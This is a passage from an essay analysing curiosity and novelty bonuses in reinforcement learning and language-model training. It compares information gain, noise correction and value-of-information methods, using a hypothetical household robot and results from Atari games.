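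Trying to fix this by measuring everything for a standard reader who starts out knowing nothing would make a television showing static the richest source, because static is as full of information as a signal can be. Nagel takes up Jürgen Schmidhuber's explanation that static is boring because it has no regularities anyone could learn. The information-gain bonus avoids this mistake because it rewards learning how the environment works, and static teaches an agent nothing about that. But it would still reward learning the carpet's pattern, which is a lasting feature of the flat.

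Counting bits also leaves out what seems to make the truth about how stars form bigger than the truth about two grains of sand. Suppose an agent knows that one of two laws governs every falling body, and thinks them equally likely. Finding out which law is true gives it one bit, and so does finding out whether a coin landed heads or tails. Unlike the coin, the law settles countless other questions. But the agent already knew that those questions all depended on which law was true, so its information gain includes that uncertainty only once. Ross thinks some inquiries are better because they are more fertile, but here the fertile inquiry gets the same bonus as the barren one.

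A bonus for compression does better on this point. Suppose an agent has stored the patterns of a thousand carpets at 4 bits each, and then discovers a 50-bit weaving rule that generates all of them. It can now store in 50 bits what used to take 4,000, whereas memorizing one more carpet would have saved nothing. Rewarding such savings favours explanations over lists, which is what Ross's student with his dates needed. The *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) goes much further and treats this kind of curiosity, which avoids both random and easily compressed patterns, as the single core objective of human and artificial agents. But compression can't fully explain what is worth knowing. If a 50-bit rule generated a thousand 4-bit medical records, finding it would save just as much as finding the weaving rule, yet hardly anyone would value the two discoveries equally.

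So the defence faces a dilemma. If bits measure the amount of truth, an inquirer who wants as much truth as possible will look at the carpet before the medical test, so significance must be something other than amount. If they don't, Treanor may still be right that significant truths are bigger, but the information-gain bonus doesn't measure their size.

### Learned features as a judgement of relevance

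The figures for the carpet and the test depend on how the robot describes them. A robot that registers only that there is a carpet has no pattern to learn. A robot that records twenty blood values instead of "ill" or "healthy" might gain more from the test than from the carpet. The theorem about representation doesn't rule this out, since it covers only changes of description that lose no information. Every designer judges, deliberately or not, which details are relevant enough to include.

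The best-known attempt to automate this judgement is Pathak and colleagues' filter, which trains a network to infer what action the agent has just taken. In the flat, the network has to distinguish turning towards the carpet from turning towards the diary. To do that, it needs to recognize a carpet but doesn't need to know which of the 16 patterns the carpet has. Training therefore doesn't push it to keep the pattern, and the carpet may lose most of its appeal, as it should. But the medical result may lose its appeal for the same reason. The robot's movements don't affect its owner's health, so the result doesn't help the network infer how the robot moved.

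The filter selects for what an agent can control, but many important things, such as earthquakes and the weather, are beyond anyone's control. Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel's reward for impact has a similar bias, because it rewards an agent for how much its actions change its own summary of the scene. It would reward the robot more for rearranging the furniture than for reading the test, and it could reward knocking over a bookcase as much as putting one up. Nagel notes that agents rewarded for surprise do better when they predict lasting features of the environment instead of raw sensations. That is sensible advice, but a carpet is also a lasting feature, so an agent could still be rewarded for studying one.

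Features can also reflect a much better judgement of what matters. If the designer trains the network to predict which patients will recover, it will keep the medical result and need not keep the carpet's pattern, so the usual prediction-error formula will send the robot to the test. A novelty bonus can therefore favour important information. The indifference argument still holds, because the designer supplied the judgement by choosing what to train the network on, and the bonus only measures surprise within the limits of that choice.

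A judgement of relevance fixed in advance can also miss things that turn out to matter. If the carpet were giving off a poisonous dye, a robot that kept only the information that used to predict recovery might never notice the carpet. Schmitt and Lahroodi value curiosity because it fixes our attention on things we had no reason to care about. The more strictly a designer filters for what already seems relevant, the less the agent will attend to such things.

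### What the extrinsic reward adds

Most agents with a novelty bonus also receive an extrinsic reward, which does reflect what the designer wants. Whether this reward corrects the bonus depends on the weight β.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for bringing medicine to an ill owner, and can do so only after reading the test. Since the owner has a 10% chance of being ill, reading the test earns one point on average. If the bonus is β points per bit, the carpet is worth 4β points and the test is worth 0.469β + 1, so the robot will prefer the carpet whenever β is more than about 0.28. The order may not matter if the robot has time for both. But if β is 0.3 and every room in a large building has an unfamiliar carpet, there is always a carpet worth more (1.2 points) than the test (1.14 points).

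The designer can lower β, but this also weakens the bonus where the agent needs it. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, Nagel reports an estimate that random play reaches the first reward only once in 500,000 attempts. Until the agent reaches that reward, the bonus is its only learning signal.

In The Gradient's *Artificial Curiosity as Moral Virtue*, Syed Hussain Ather suggests that the problem solves itself, since the reward for curiosity disappears once an agent understands an object, and the external reward can then take over. Baldassarre makes a related point about people and robots, that hunger comes back but the motivation to learn a particular thing tends to go away for good once the agent has learned it. The reward for exploring any one carpet does fade, which helps in a nine-room maze, where the novelties soon run out, but not in a place that keeps supplying new ones.

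Designers also often protect their agents from trivia by choosing their surroundings. Baldassarre describes a competition that uses his two-phase test, in which a simulated robot arm plays with some objects and then has to re-create arrangements of them. The robot doesn't know the tasks while it plays, but it can still learn useful things because the organisers chose the objects.

### Whether "virtuous" and "vicious" apply

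A novelty bonus is just a number that a program uses in training, so it makes little sense to call the bonus itself vicious. The word applies more plausibly to the policy that training produces, because a policy is a fairly stable set of dispositions. In the simplest designs, an engineer can delete the bonus when training ends and the agent will go on exploring as before, because only more training would change its behaviour. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) discusses machine ethics in general and locates virtue in the stable habits of a policy, rather than in rules or a single reward.

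The objection also leaves out designs in which the bonus does more than train the agent. Baldassarre notes that motivations can select behaviour as well as generate learning signals. Some agents estimate how much each action would teach them and then take the most informative one. In those agents the bonus helps determine the choice, which makes it more like a desire.

Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, gives a reason to deny that even these agents are curious. Writing in 2023 about language models such as ChatGPT, she grants that they learn things but argues that learning doesn't matter to them. She adds that their makers' preferences shape what they produce, and that they pursue nothing unless someone tells them to. That last claim doesn't fit an agent that explores Super Mario Bros without being given a task. Brainard could answer that the designer told it to explore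 by rewarding it for exploring. But evolution gave animals their curiosity, and nobody thinks this makes them any less curious. Her point that learning doesn't matter to the machine is harder to answer, and it would apply to a machine with any objective, including one that took full account of significance.

Ross's view lets us set that dispute aside. He counts a fieldmouse as curious, but finds it implausible that any appreciation of intellectual goods explains its curiosity. So an agent driven by novelty could be curious as a mouse is and still lack the virtue, which requires valuing knowledge for its own sake.

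But the virtue may not need elaborate thoughts about knowledge. Ross borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between helping someone because it is right and helping them because they are suffering. He thinks good curiosity, such as Hamish's about Ben Nevis, is usually like the second. Ross suggests that one way to find out what people really value is to consider how they would behave if circumstances were different. We can test an agent in the same way, by swapping the importance of two facts and seeing whether its choice changes. An agent trained only on the usual bonuses has had no training that would make its choice change. It therefore fails a fairly modest test of virtue, and we can see this without knowing whether it has an inner life.

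This also shows what is wrong with Ather's hope, in The Gradient, that machines could develop something comparable to the moral virtue of curiosity by reasoning their way through their environments. He mentions Aquinas's warning about disordered desires for truth, but the reward he describes is proportional to information gain, so it ranks the carpet above the diary. Ross rejects the view that the virtue is a disposition to be curious often and to act on that curiosity, and an agent that maximizes Ather's reward has much the same disposition.

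Other recent work applies the language of virtue to AI more cautiously. Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, thinks algorithms could surpass people in visual accuracy and fairness, but that people will probably keep a lasting advantage in creativity and intellectual autonomy. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents should behave in line with the ideals of a virtuous human inquirer, and discusses honesty and truthfulness in particular. Such a standard for behaviour is useful even to someone who agrees with Brainard that nothing matters to these systems.

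*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) comes close to applying such a standard to curiosity. It found that language models seldom ask users curious questions, and that asking more of them isn't necessarily more useful. It recommends questions that are timely, relevant and easy to deal with, and that don't interrupt what the user is trying to do. These recommendations, drawn from studying conversations, are close to Ross's requirements of timeliness and discernment. But the models it studied were talking to people, not exploring for a novelty bonus.

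Calling the robot "vicious" is harder to justify than calling it "indifferent". A mouse that shreds a diary for its nest isn't a busybody, and we blame whoever left the diary on the floor. Similarly, if the robot reads the neighbour's diary, the designer who gave it a three-bit bonus for doing so is probably to blame.

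## Experiments on agents that collect trivial information

Researchers have observed real agents making choices similar to those of the hypothetical household robot that studies a carpet before its owner's medical test. Most of these experiments took place in mazes and video games, where researchers can measure how much the bonus hurt the agent's performance.

### The noisy TV

The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* used a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also got a bonus for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time.

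The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

The bonus for a new corridor soon fades, but the television keeps producing one because even an agent with a perfect model of it can't predict the next channel. If there are 16 equally likely channels, each press of the button gives 4 bits of surprise, however many times the agent has pressed it before.

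Pathak and colleagues designed their filter to prevent this, and some of the agents in the maze used it. It fails here because it keeps whatever the agent's actions affect, and the agent has the remote control. To infer from two successive views that the agent pressed the button, the network has to detect that the channel changed, so training encourages it to keep information about what is on the screen.

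The study added the television because its researchers hadn't seen the problem in ordinary games. Three of them soon saw it in another study. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent with a prediction-error bonus on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so its forecasts there never improved. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

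In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found another natural case in Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a maze. Driving out of the side of the maze and back in puts the banks in new random places. An agent trained only on prediction error, with the filter, kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its score rose, since a bank sometimes appeared right on top of the car. But the part of the maze it covered shrank sharply, so the score alone would have made the bonus seem to be working.

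### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues start from a standard result in statistics, which splits the expected error of a forecast into three parts. Noise is the unpredictability of the thing itself. Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong kind of model. Variance is the error that comes from having seen too little data, and it shrinks as more data comes in. A useful bonus would reward only variance, but the agent observes only the total. They therefore estimate the noise and subtract it:

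r_bonus = average of [(s′ − ŝ′)² − η · σ̂²]

The average is over all the numbers in an observation. Here s′ is the true value, ŝ′ is the predicted value, and σ̂² is the predicted variance of the true value around ŝ′. The designer sets η, which controls how much of the estimated noise to subtract.

The network learns both forecasts together by minimizing

(s′ − ŝ′)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) · log σ̂²

The first term reduces the penalty for errors where σ̂² is large. The second penalizes a large σ̂², with weight λ, so the network can't simply raise it everywhere. With λ at 1, the total is lowest when σ̂² equals the average remaining squared error. If the screen shows 0 or 1 at random, for example, the best forecast is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25 and σ̂² settles at 0.25. With η at 1, the bonus is then zero.

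The correction passed several tests. In the simplest, a network received pairs of handwritten digits. The same image always followed a 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. The ordinary bonus stayed much higher for the unpredictable pairs, and the corrected bonus ended up equal for both kinds of pair.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues then tested agents in small grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. This noise greatly reduced the number of distinct states visited by agents with the ordinary prediction-error bonus, but hardly affected agents with the corrected one. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they added a button that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The corrected agent did better than all three rivals with the button, but two of them, including one that used the filter,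 did better than it without the button.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has limits. The network is not guaranteed to subtract exactly the noise, and its noise estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent is supposed to go. In Bank Heist, the corrected agent covered more of the maze but scored worse, because the uncorrected agent had been earning points by accident while caught in the trap.

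Information gain avoids noise without a separate correction, at least in theory. Because information is symmetric, the formula for the information-gain bonus can also be written as

r_bonus = H(S′ | h, a) − H(S′ | h, a, Θ)

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what it will see next. The second is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew exactly how the environment works. For a television with 16 random channels, both terms are 4 bits, so the bonus is zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that a curious agent would ideally estimate this difference directly, but that nobody has found a practical way to do so for complex observations such as images. Their method estimates it indirectly, by subtraction.

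### Learnable trivia

The same formula still gives the carpet its full 4 bits, because a robot that knew everything about the flat would also know the pattern, so the second term is zero. Subtracting estimated noise gives much the same result, because a carpet looks the same every time and there is no lasting noise to subtract. Both methods remove the reward for what an agent can't learn and keep it for whatever it can, whether or not it is worth learning, as expected from the indifference argument.

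Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation, one of the bonuses in the photograph experiment, to avoid rewarding noise. It uses a neural network with random weights that is never trained, and a second network that learns to copy the first one's output for each observation the agent meets. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, so it is large for observations unlike any the agent has seen and small for familiar ones. Because the first network always gives the same output for the same picture, the second has nothing random to predict. If the agent watches a coin being flipped, the pictures of heads and tails both soon become familiar, and the bonus shrinks.

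Yet the button that brought up random photographs trapped this agent too. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the method remains vulnerable when a trap contains many new states. This is a kind of attraction to learnable trivia. Any one photograph would have stopped earning a bonus after enough viewings, but there were too many for the agent to exhaust. The corrected agent seems to have escaped only because the photographs came in random order. If they had come in a fixed order, it could have learned to predict each one from the last, and would have earned a bonus for doing so.

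An agent trained with random network distillation also developed a pointless habit in Montezuma's Revenge. It averaged 8,152 points after 1.97 billion frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. But Burda and colleagues noticed that once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!.

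They tentatively attribute this to the difficulty of reaching dangerous states, which keeps those states rare in the agent's experience. This fits one early episode, in which the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, as well as when it picked up an object. A player who has cleared the same skull hundreds of times has little left to learn about it. The habit is harmless in a game, where dying only sends the player back to the start, but it could lead a physical robot to hurt someone.

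The same agent also rarely saved the keys it needed to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but is used up. To get through the last two doors, the agent must leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points at once. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave it too little reason to do this. An unused key shows the agent nothing new and is important only because of what it will open much later, so the bonus can reflect that importance only if it is very large for the rooms behind the last doors.

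### Games where novelty is enough

In many games, though, chasing novelty works well. The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction error as their only reward and no signal when a game ended. In about 70% of the games, they still scored higher than an agent pressing buttons at random. That is a low standard, but in some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score.

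An agent rewarded only with a novelty bonus can still learn to score points in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns a larger bonus as it clears the wall. It also learns to stay alive, because losing all its lives would bring back the full wall, which it has seen many times. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that agents trained only on random network distillation consistently reached more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run reached 21.

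The study's explanation is that game designers are good at guiding players by putting new things where players need to go to make progress. If so, the designers had already judged what matters, and the agent benefited from their judgement, just as the rats in Nagel's example benefited from the objects experimenters had put in their cages.

The study didn't test this explanation, but some of its results are consistent with it. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents sometimes did worse than random play, apparently because exploring had little to do with scoring. In Pong, a simple tennis game, a player wins by getting the ball past the opponent, but the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing. When the researchers put such agents on both sides, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. The agent learned a real skill, returning the ball, without any teacher, but only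 part of that skill helps it win.

### Novelty search

An older line of work makes a stronger claim for novelty, that ignoring a goal can be the best way to reach it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search in papers from 2008 and 2011, using programs that improve by a process like natural selection. A researcher runs many programs, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. Normally the programs that come closest to the goal are copied. Novelty search instead copies those whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier programs, often measured by the distance to the most similar earlier behaviour.

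A deceptive maze shows why this might help. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall, and the way round starts in the opposite direction. Programs rewarded for ending up close to the goal will go straight to the wall and stay there, because the first part of the correct route takes them farther away. Novelty search stops rewarding programs for ending up at the wall once a few have done so. Programs that end up somewhere else then do better, and eventually one of them gets round the wall.

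This supports Schmitt and Lahroodi's view that curiosity is valuable partly because it is independent of our interests. Someone who looked only where the goal seemed to be would never solve the maze. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, researchers in this field often find much more interesting solutions when they don't select only for success at the goal.

But a maze favours novelty search because its walls limit the number of wrong places a program can end up, so the search eventually runs out of them. The researcher also has to choose how to measure the difference between two behaviours. If the measure is where a program ends up, novelty search spreads programs through the maze. If it were how many times a program turns on the spot, programs could earn rewards forever by spinning a little more. By choosing the first measure, the researcher has already decided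 that location matters and spinning doesn't.

### The other fifty-nine games

Much of the early evidence for novelty bonuses came from games that researchers picked because they were hard to explore. Bellemare and colleagues chose five of the 60 available Atari games because a simpler method, ε-greedy, explores them inefficiently. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates best but occasionally (say, 1% of the time) picks one at random.

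Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared several bonuses with ε-greedy on all 60 games. They trained every agent with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames. Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture are hard to explore, and the last three games in the table are easy.

| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | Pseudo-counts | Prediction error with filter | Random network distillation |
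|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 11,821 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 12,133 | 11,595 | 2,675 |
| Up 'n Down | 38,976 | 14,959 | 24,751 | 22,559 |

The bonuses helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but gave no visible advantage in the other six games that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard with sparse rewards. Over all 60 games, the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the others. By raw final score, random network distillation beat ε-greedy in 25 games, tied in one and lost in 34, although many of the differences are tiny.

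Ali Taïga and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the bonuses' results. Researchers normally tune the bonus weight β on Montezuma's Revenge, which might favour too much exploring, so the team retuned it on five other games. This improved scores on those five, but not on easy games outside those five. They also extended training to a billion frames. On the hard games, this helped only random network distillation, and only on Montezuma's Revenge. A method with no bonus, which adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network, gave the most consistent improvements over the whole set of games.

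These results show that bonuses often don't raise scores, but they don't show that the agents were chasing trivia, since you can't tell from a score what an agent did instead of scoring. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest instead that Rainbow may make the bonus redundant. Rainbow stores past experiences and more often replays those where it misjudged the reward to come, so it can learn a lot from an important event that happened only once. It therefore already favors experiences that bear on the score, whereas a novelty bonus favors unfamiliar ones.

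How much a novelty bonus can add depends on the learning algorithm. In Venture, Burda and colleagues' agent scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with random network distillation. But Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus, so a bonus had much less room to improve its score.

Montezuma's Revenge soon stopped being much of an obstacle. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a method in which agents return to places they have already reached and explore from there. Their scores were high enough to trigger a bug in the game's score counter, which the researchers had to fix so that agents could learn to score more than a million.

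### Switching off the bonus

If a bonus helps in some games and hurts in others, an obvious remedy is to use it only where it helps. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) use a simple map to explain the harm. At the start of training, every location is new, so bonuses are spread evenly over the map, while the extrinsic rewards are all near the top. An agent that maximizes the sum of the two may follow the bottom corridor, where it can collect many small bonuses, and never go up. The extrinsic rewards in this example are easy to find, so the agent would do better with no bonus.

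They therefore let the agent pursue the sum only on the condition that it earns as much extrinsic reward as the best agent trained on extrinsic reward alone. Nobody knows in advance how much that is, so they estimate it during training:

1. They train two policies together. One maximizes extrinsic reward only, and the other maximizes extrinsic reward plus the bonus.
2. They compare how much extrinsic reward the two policies earn.
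3. If the policy with the bonus earns less, they raise a number α. That policy's reward at each step is (1 + α) · r_ext + r_bonus, so raising α makes the bonus count for less.
4. If it earns more, they lower α, and the bonus counts for more.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that ignores the bonus earns very little at first, so the condition is easy to meet and the method leaves the bonus unrestricted. In James Bond, where random network distillation did substantially worse than no bonus, the method suppresses the bonus. Chen and colleagues' agent matched the better of these two alternatives in both games, and they report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. Using a different learning algorithm, Ali Taïga and colleagues had found that random network distillation slightly improved the score in James Bond (840 points against 722 for ε-greedy). Whether a bonus helps or hurts in a given game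 can therefore depend on the rest of the agent's design, which is a good reason to adjust α during training instead of fixing it beforehand.

This method addresses distraction, the second of the five faults in the older literature on curiosity, but not idleness. Once the household robot has read the medical test and fetched the medicine, it can't earn any more extrinsic reward, so it meets the condition whatever it does next. It can then spend the afternoon studying the carpet or reading the neighbour's diary, and the bonus will still rank the carpet first. The condition limits how much extrinsic reward the agent may give up for novelty, but it doesn't help the agent choose between novelties.

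### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added similar bonuses to the training of language models. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities. Researchers commonly improve the models' reasoning by setting them problems, such as mathematics questions, and rewarding correct final answers. Models trained this way often repeat the same few lines of reasoning, even when a different approach would work better.

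*Count Counts* (2025) gives a language model a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning. A language model hardly ever writes the same passage twice, so the method bases the bonus on a pseudo-count, which it estimates with random coin flips. Each time the model visits a state, the program flips a coin and records +1 or −1. The average of these numbers tends toward zero as visits add up, and after N visits its square is 1/N on average. A small network learns to predict the flips, and since they are random, the best it can do is predict their average. An output far from zero therefore means that the model has rarely been in a similar state. The paper reports more varied chains of reasoning and significantly better results than strong baselines on difficult reasoning benchmarks.

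*CDE* (2025) instead gives a larger bonus to answers with higher perplexity, which it uses to measure surprise. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step. If the model gave every token it wrote a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2.

Rewarding perplexity is risky because nonsense has very high perplexity. If a model inserts an irrelevant remark about the weather into a proof, the proof becomes more surprising but no better. *CDE* warns that an unlimited bonus might reward surprising answers that are inaccurate or of low quality, or keep the model exploring so much that it never settles on good answers. It therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward and shrinks that fraction during training. If a wrong answer earns zero reward, this cap gives it no bonus, however surprising it is.

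Much like the agent with the remote control, the model can produce its own surprise indefinitely by choosing unlikely words. Pathak and colleagues' filter would not help, because every word results from the model's own action.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) takes a bigger risk by training a model without checking its answers. It compares different attempts at the same problem and rewards those whose reasoning is consistent and stable. This works only if the attempts differ, so the method adds a bonus for reasoning steps to which the model assigns low probability. A penalty keeps a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the bonus, but a line of reasoning can be unlikely and worthless without containing any bizarre words. Since the bonus isn't tied to correct answers, only the consistency reward discourages such reasoning, and it can also reward reasoning that is consistently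 wrong.

*Count Counts* treats novelty without quality as a danger but does not measure how often it occurs. Its improvements come from problems whose answers a program can check, and its method is designed to preserve the reward for correct answers. The novelty bonus adds variety, and the reward for correctness separates good novelty from bad. This combination makes sense for mathematics, but it would be much riskier for essays or advice, where there is no answer key and an odd answer might earn a bonus just for being odd.

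*CDE* also uses a second signal that looks more promising. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes it as uncertainty estimated from the variance among several critics, which are networks that predict how much reward the model will earn. Their predictions differ where the training hasn't yet settled what an answer is worth. A carpet pattern that had no effect on the reward would cause no lasting difference between their predictions, however unfamiliar it was. This signal still depends on the reward covering everything that matters, but it measures uncertainty about value, not just about what comes next.

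*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* describes an agent that operates phone apps. When the agent is uncertain about an app it hasn't seen before, it looks up outside information and writes itself a reference card. The method uses no training bonus. Uncertainty determines when the agent looks something up, but the task determines which app it uses, so it has no incentive to look for unfamiliar apps.

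## Weighing information by its value for decisions

Someone deciding whether to have a medical test can ask how the result would change what they do. If they would do the same thing whatever it showed, the test is no use for that decision, even if they are very unsure what the result will be. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, turned this idea into a calculation of what decision theorists call the value of information.

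### The gain from knowing before deciding

The value of information is the result you can expect if you decide after making an observation, minus the result you can expect if you decide now:

value = E_x[max_a E(U | a, x)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here x is what the observation might show, a is an action, U measures how good the outcome is, and E is an average weighted by probability. In the first term you choose the best action separately for each possible x, while in the second you choose one action for all of them.

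The household robot's owner has a 10% chance of being ill. Suppose that the owner loses 100 points if an illness goes untreated, and that treatment always works but loses the owner 20 points. Without the test, the owner does best to do nothing, which has an expected loss of 10 points (10% of 100), compared with 20 for treatment. With the test, the owner gets treatment only if ill, and the expected loss falls to 2 points (10% of 20). The test is therefore worth 8 points. Learning the carpet's pattern is worth 0, because the owner would do the same thing whatever the pattern was. The test therefore ranks above the carpet by value of information, although it ranked below the carpet by information gain.

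The value also depends on the stakes:

| What the robot looks at | Chance of illness | Cost of untreated illness | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 10% | 100 | 4 bits | 0 |
| Medical test | 10% | 100 | 0.469 bits | 8 |
| Medical test | 90% | 100 | 0.469 bits | 2 |
| Medical test | 10% | 15 | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| Medical test | 10% | 1,000 | 0.469 bits | 18 |

If the owner would lose only 15 points to the illness, nobody would give up 20 to treat it, so the test result changes nothing. If the owner would lose 1,000, they would take the treatment even without a test, and the test is useful because it saves 20 points in the 90% of cases where the owner is healthy. A robot that ranked observations this way would meet the standard of virtue that novelty bonuses fail to meet, because its choice would change if two facts swapped importance.

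An observation can be informative but have no value for a decision. Suppose the test gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. A positive result then raises the chance of illness from 10% to about 14%, but treatment makes sense only above 20%, so the owner would not treat whatever the result. Three such tests with independent errors are together worth about 0.6 points, because three positive results would raise the chance to about 27%. An agent that values each observation separately will never start the series.

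### Bits about the best action

This causes trouble in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. The agent's regret is the reward it misses by not always taking the best action. A method called the knowledge gradient applies the value of information directly, by calculating how much one more try of each action would improve the agent's next decision.

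An agent can value a try by how much the result would improve its next decision. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a case where this measure fails. One machine pays out one point half the time. Another pays out one point either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and the agent gives the better possibility a 20% chance. Even if the agent tried the second machine once and won, it should still expect that machine to pay out less than half the time. A single try therefore has no value by this measure, so the agent never tries the second machine and loses an average of 0.05 points a round compared with always playing the better one.

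They propose information-directed sampling instead. The agent counts bits, but only bits about which action is best, and in each round it minimizes

(expected regret)² / (information gained about the best action)

For example, an action expected to lose 0.5 points and yield 1 bit scores 0.25, which beats the higher score of 0.5 for an action expected to lose 0.1 points and yield 0.02 bits. The agent may also pick at random between two actions if mixing them scores lower than either action alone. With the two slot machines, each try of the second one yields a little information about which is better, so the agent keeps trying it some of the time.

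The same rule sometimes leads the agent to take an action that it knows isn't the best. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of many machines gives 1 point and the others give nothing, but an extra machine gives a small reward whose size identifies the 1-point machine. Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best, never uses the extra machine because it can't be the best, so it has to try the others one by one. Information-directed sampling finds the 1-point machine by using the extra machine once.

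Russo and Van Roy also show how a bonus for information about everything can mislead an agent. A shop's website can show a customer any selection of its products, and the customer picks their favourite among those shown. The agent earns 1 point if that product is the customer's favourite overall, half a point if it is their second favourite, a third of a point if it is their third, and so on. The best policy is to show everything. Suppose there are 17 products and the bonus is 0.2 points per bit. After the first round, the agent knows the customer's favourite, so showing everything again would earn 1 point and no bonus. Hiding the favourite would earn half a point plus a bonus of 0.8 for 4 bits about the second favourite, for a total of 1.3. The agent therefore stops offering the customer what they like most, to learn preferences it has no use for. An agent that counts only bits about the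 best selection has nothing left to learn and goes on showing everything.

This rule would also stop the household robot from studying the carpet, which carries no information about whether to treat the owner. But information about the best action can be trivial too. Suppose the robot must also serve the owner's tea in one of 16 cups, each equally likely to be the favourite, and loses 1 point for choosing the wrong one. The best action now includes choosing the right cup, so finding out the favourite gives 4 bits about it, compared with 0.469 from the medical test. If the robot gives up the same number of points to find out either, the ratio favours the cup, although knowing the cup is worth 0.94 points and knowing the test result is worth 8.

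### Settling for a good enough answer

The cup would matter less if the agent didn't have to learn the very best action. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent choose its own learning target, which is a rule for what to do in each possible environment. A good target needs few bits to learn and loses little reward, so the agent looks for the one with the smallest

bits needed + k · (average squared loss of reward compared with the best action)

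The designer sets k, which says how many bits it is worth learning to avoid a given loss. The robot might consider these three targets, among others:

| Target | Bits needed | Average squared loss | Total if k = 1 | Total if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment, right cup | 4.47 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Right treatment, any cup | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 9.84 |
| No treatment, any cup | 0 | 656 | 656 | 6,559 |

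With k at 1, the robot should learn whether its owner is ill and ignore the cup. With k at 10, it should learn about the cup too. With k as low as 0.0001, it should learn nothing. This measure can therefore be used to separate the illness from the cup, which a count of bits about the best action can't do.

Arumugam and Van Roy's agent updates its target before every choice:

1. It draws a sample of environments that fit what it has seen so far.
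2. For each one, it works out how much reward every action would lose.
3. It adjusts the target repeatedly, favouring actions that lose little in that environment and that it also favours in the others. Using the same action in many environments saves bits.
4. It picks one of the sampled environments at random and acts on the target for it.

They compared this agent with Thompson sampling on simulated slot machines, with up to 250 to choose from. The agent acted almost at random when k was very low and behaved like Thompson sampling when k was very high. At some settings in between, it settled early on a machine that was good enough. At others, it found the best machine with less regret than Thompson sampling, apparently because an easier target can still lead to the best action.

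In these experiments, an action doesn't affect what the agent faces later, so they don't cover cases like the unused key in Montezuma's Revenge. Arumugam and Van Roy developed the approach further in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021). *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends it to agents that build a model of their environment. "Value equivalence" means that such a model only has to be right about what affects reward, so a model of the flat could leave out the carpet. The bonus for disagreement among critics, which *CDE* uses to train language models, is a simpler, related method.

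### Whether people are more curious about useful things

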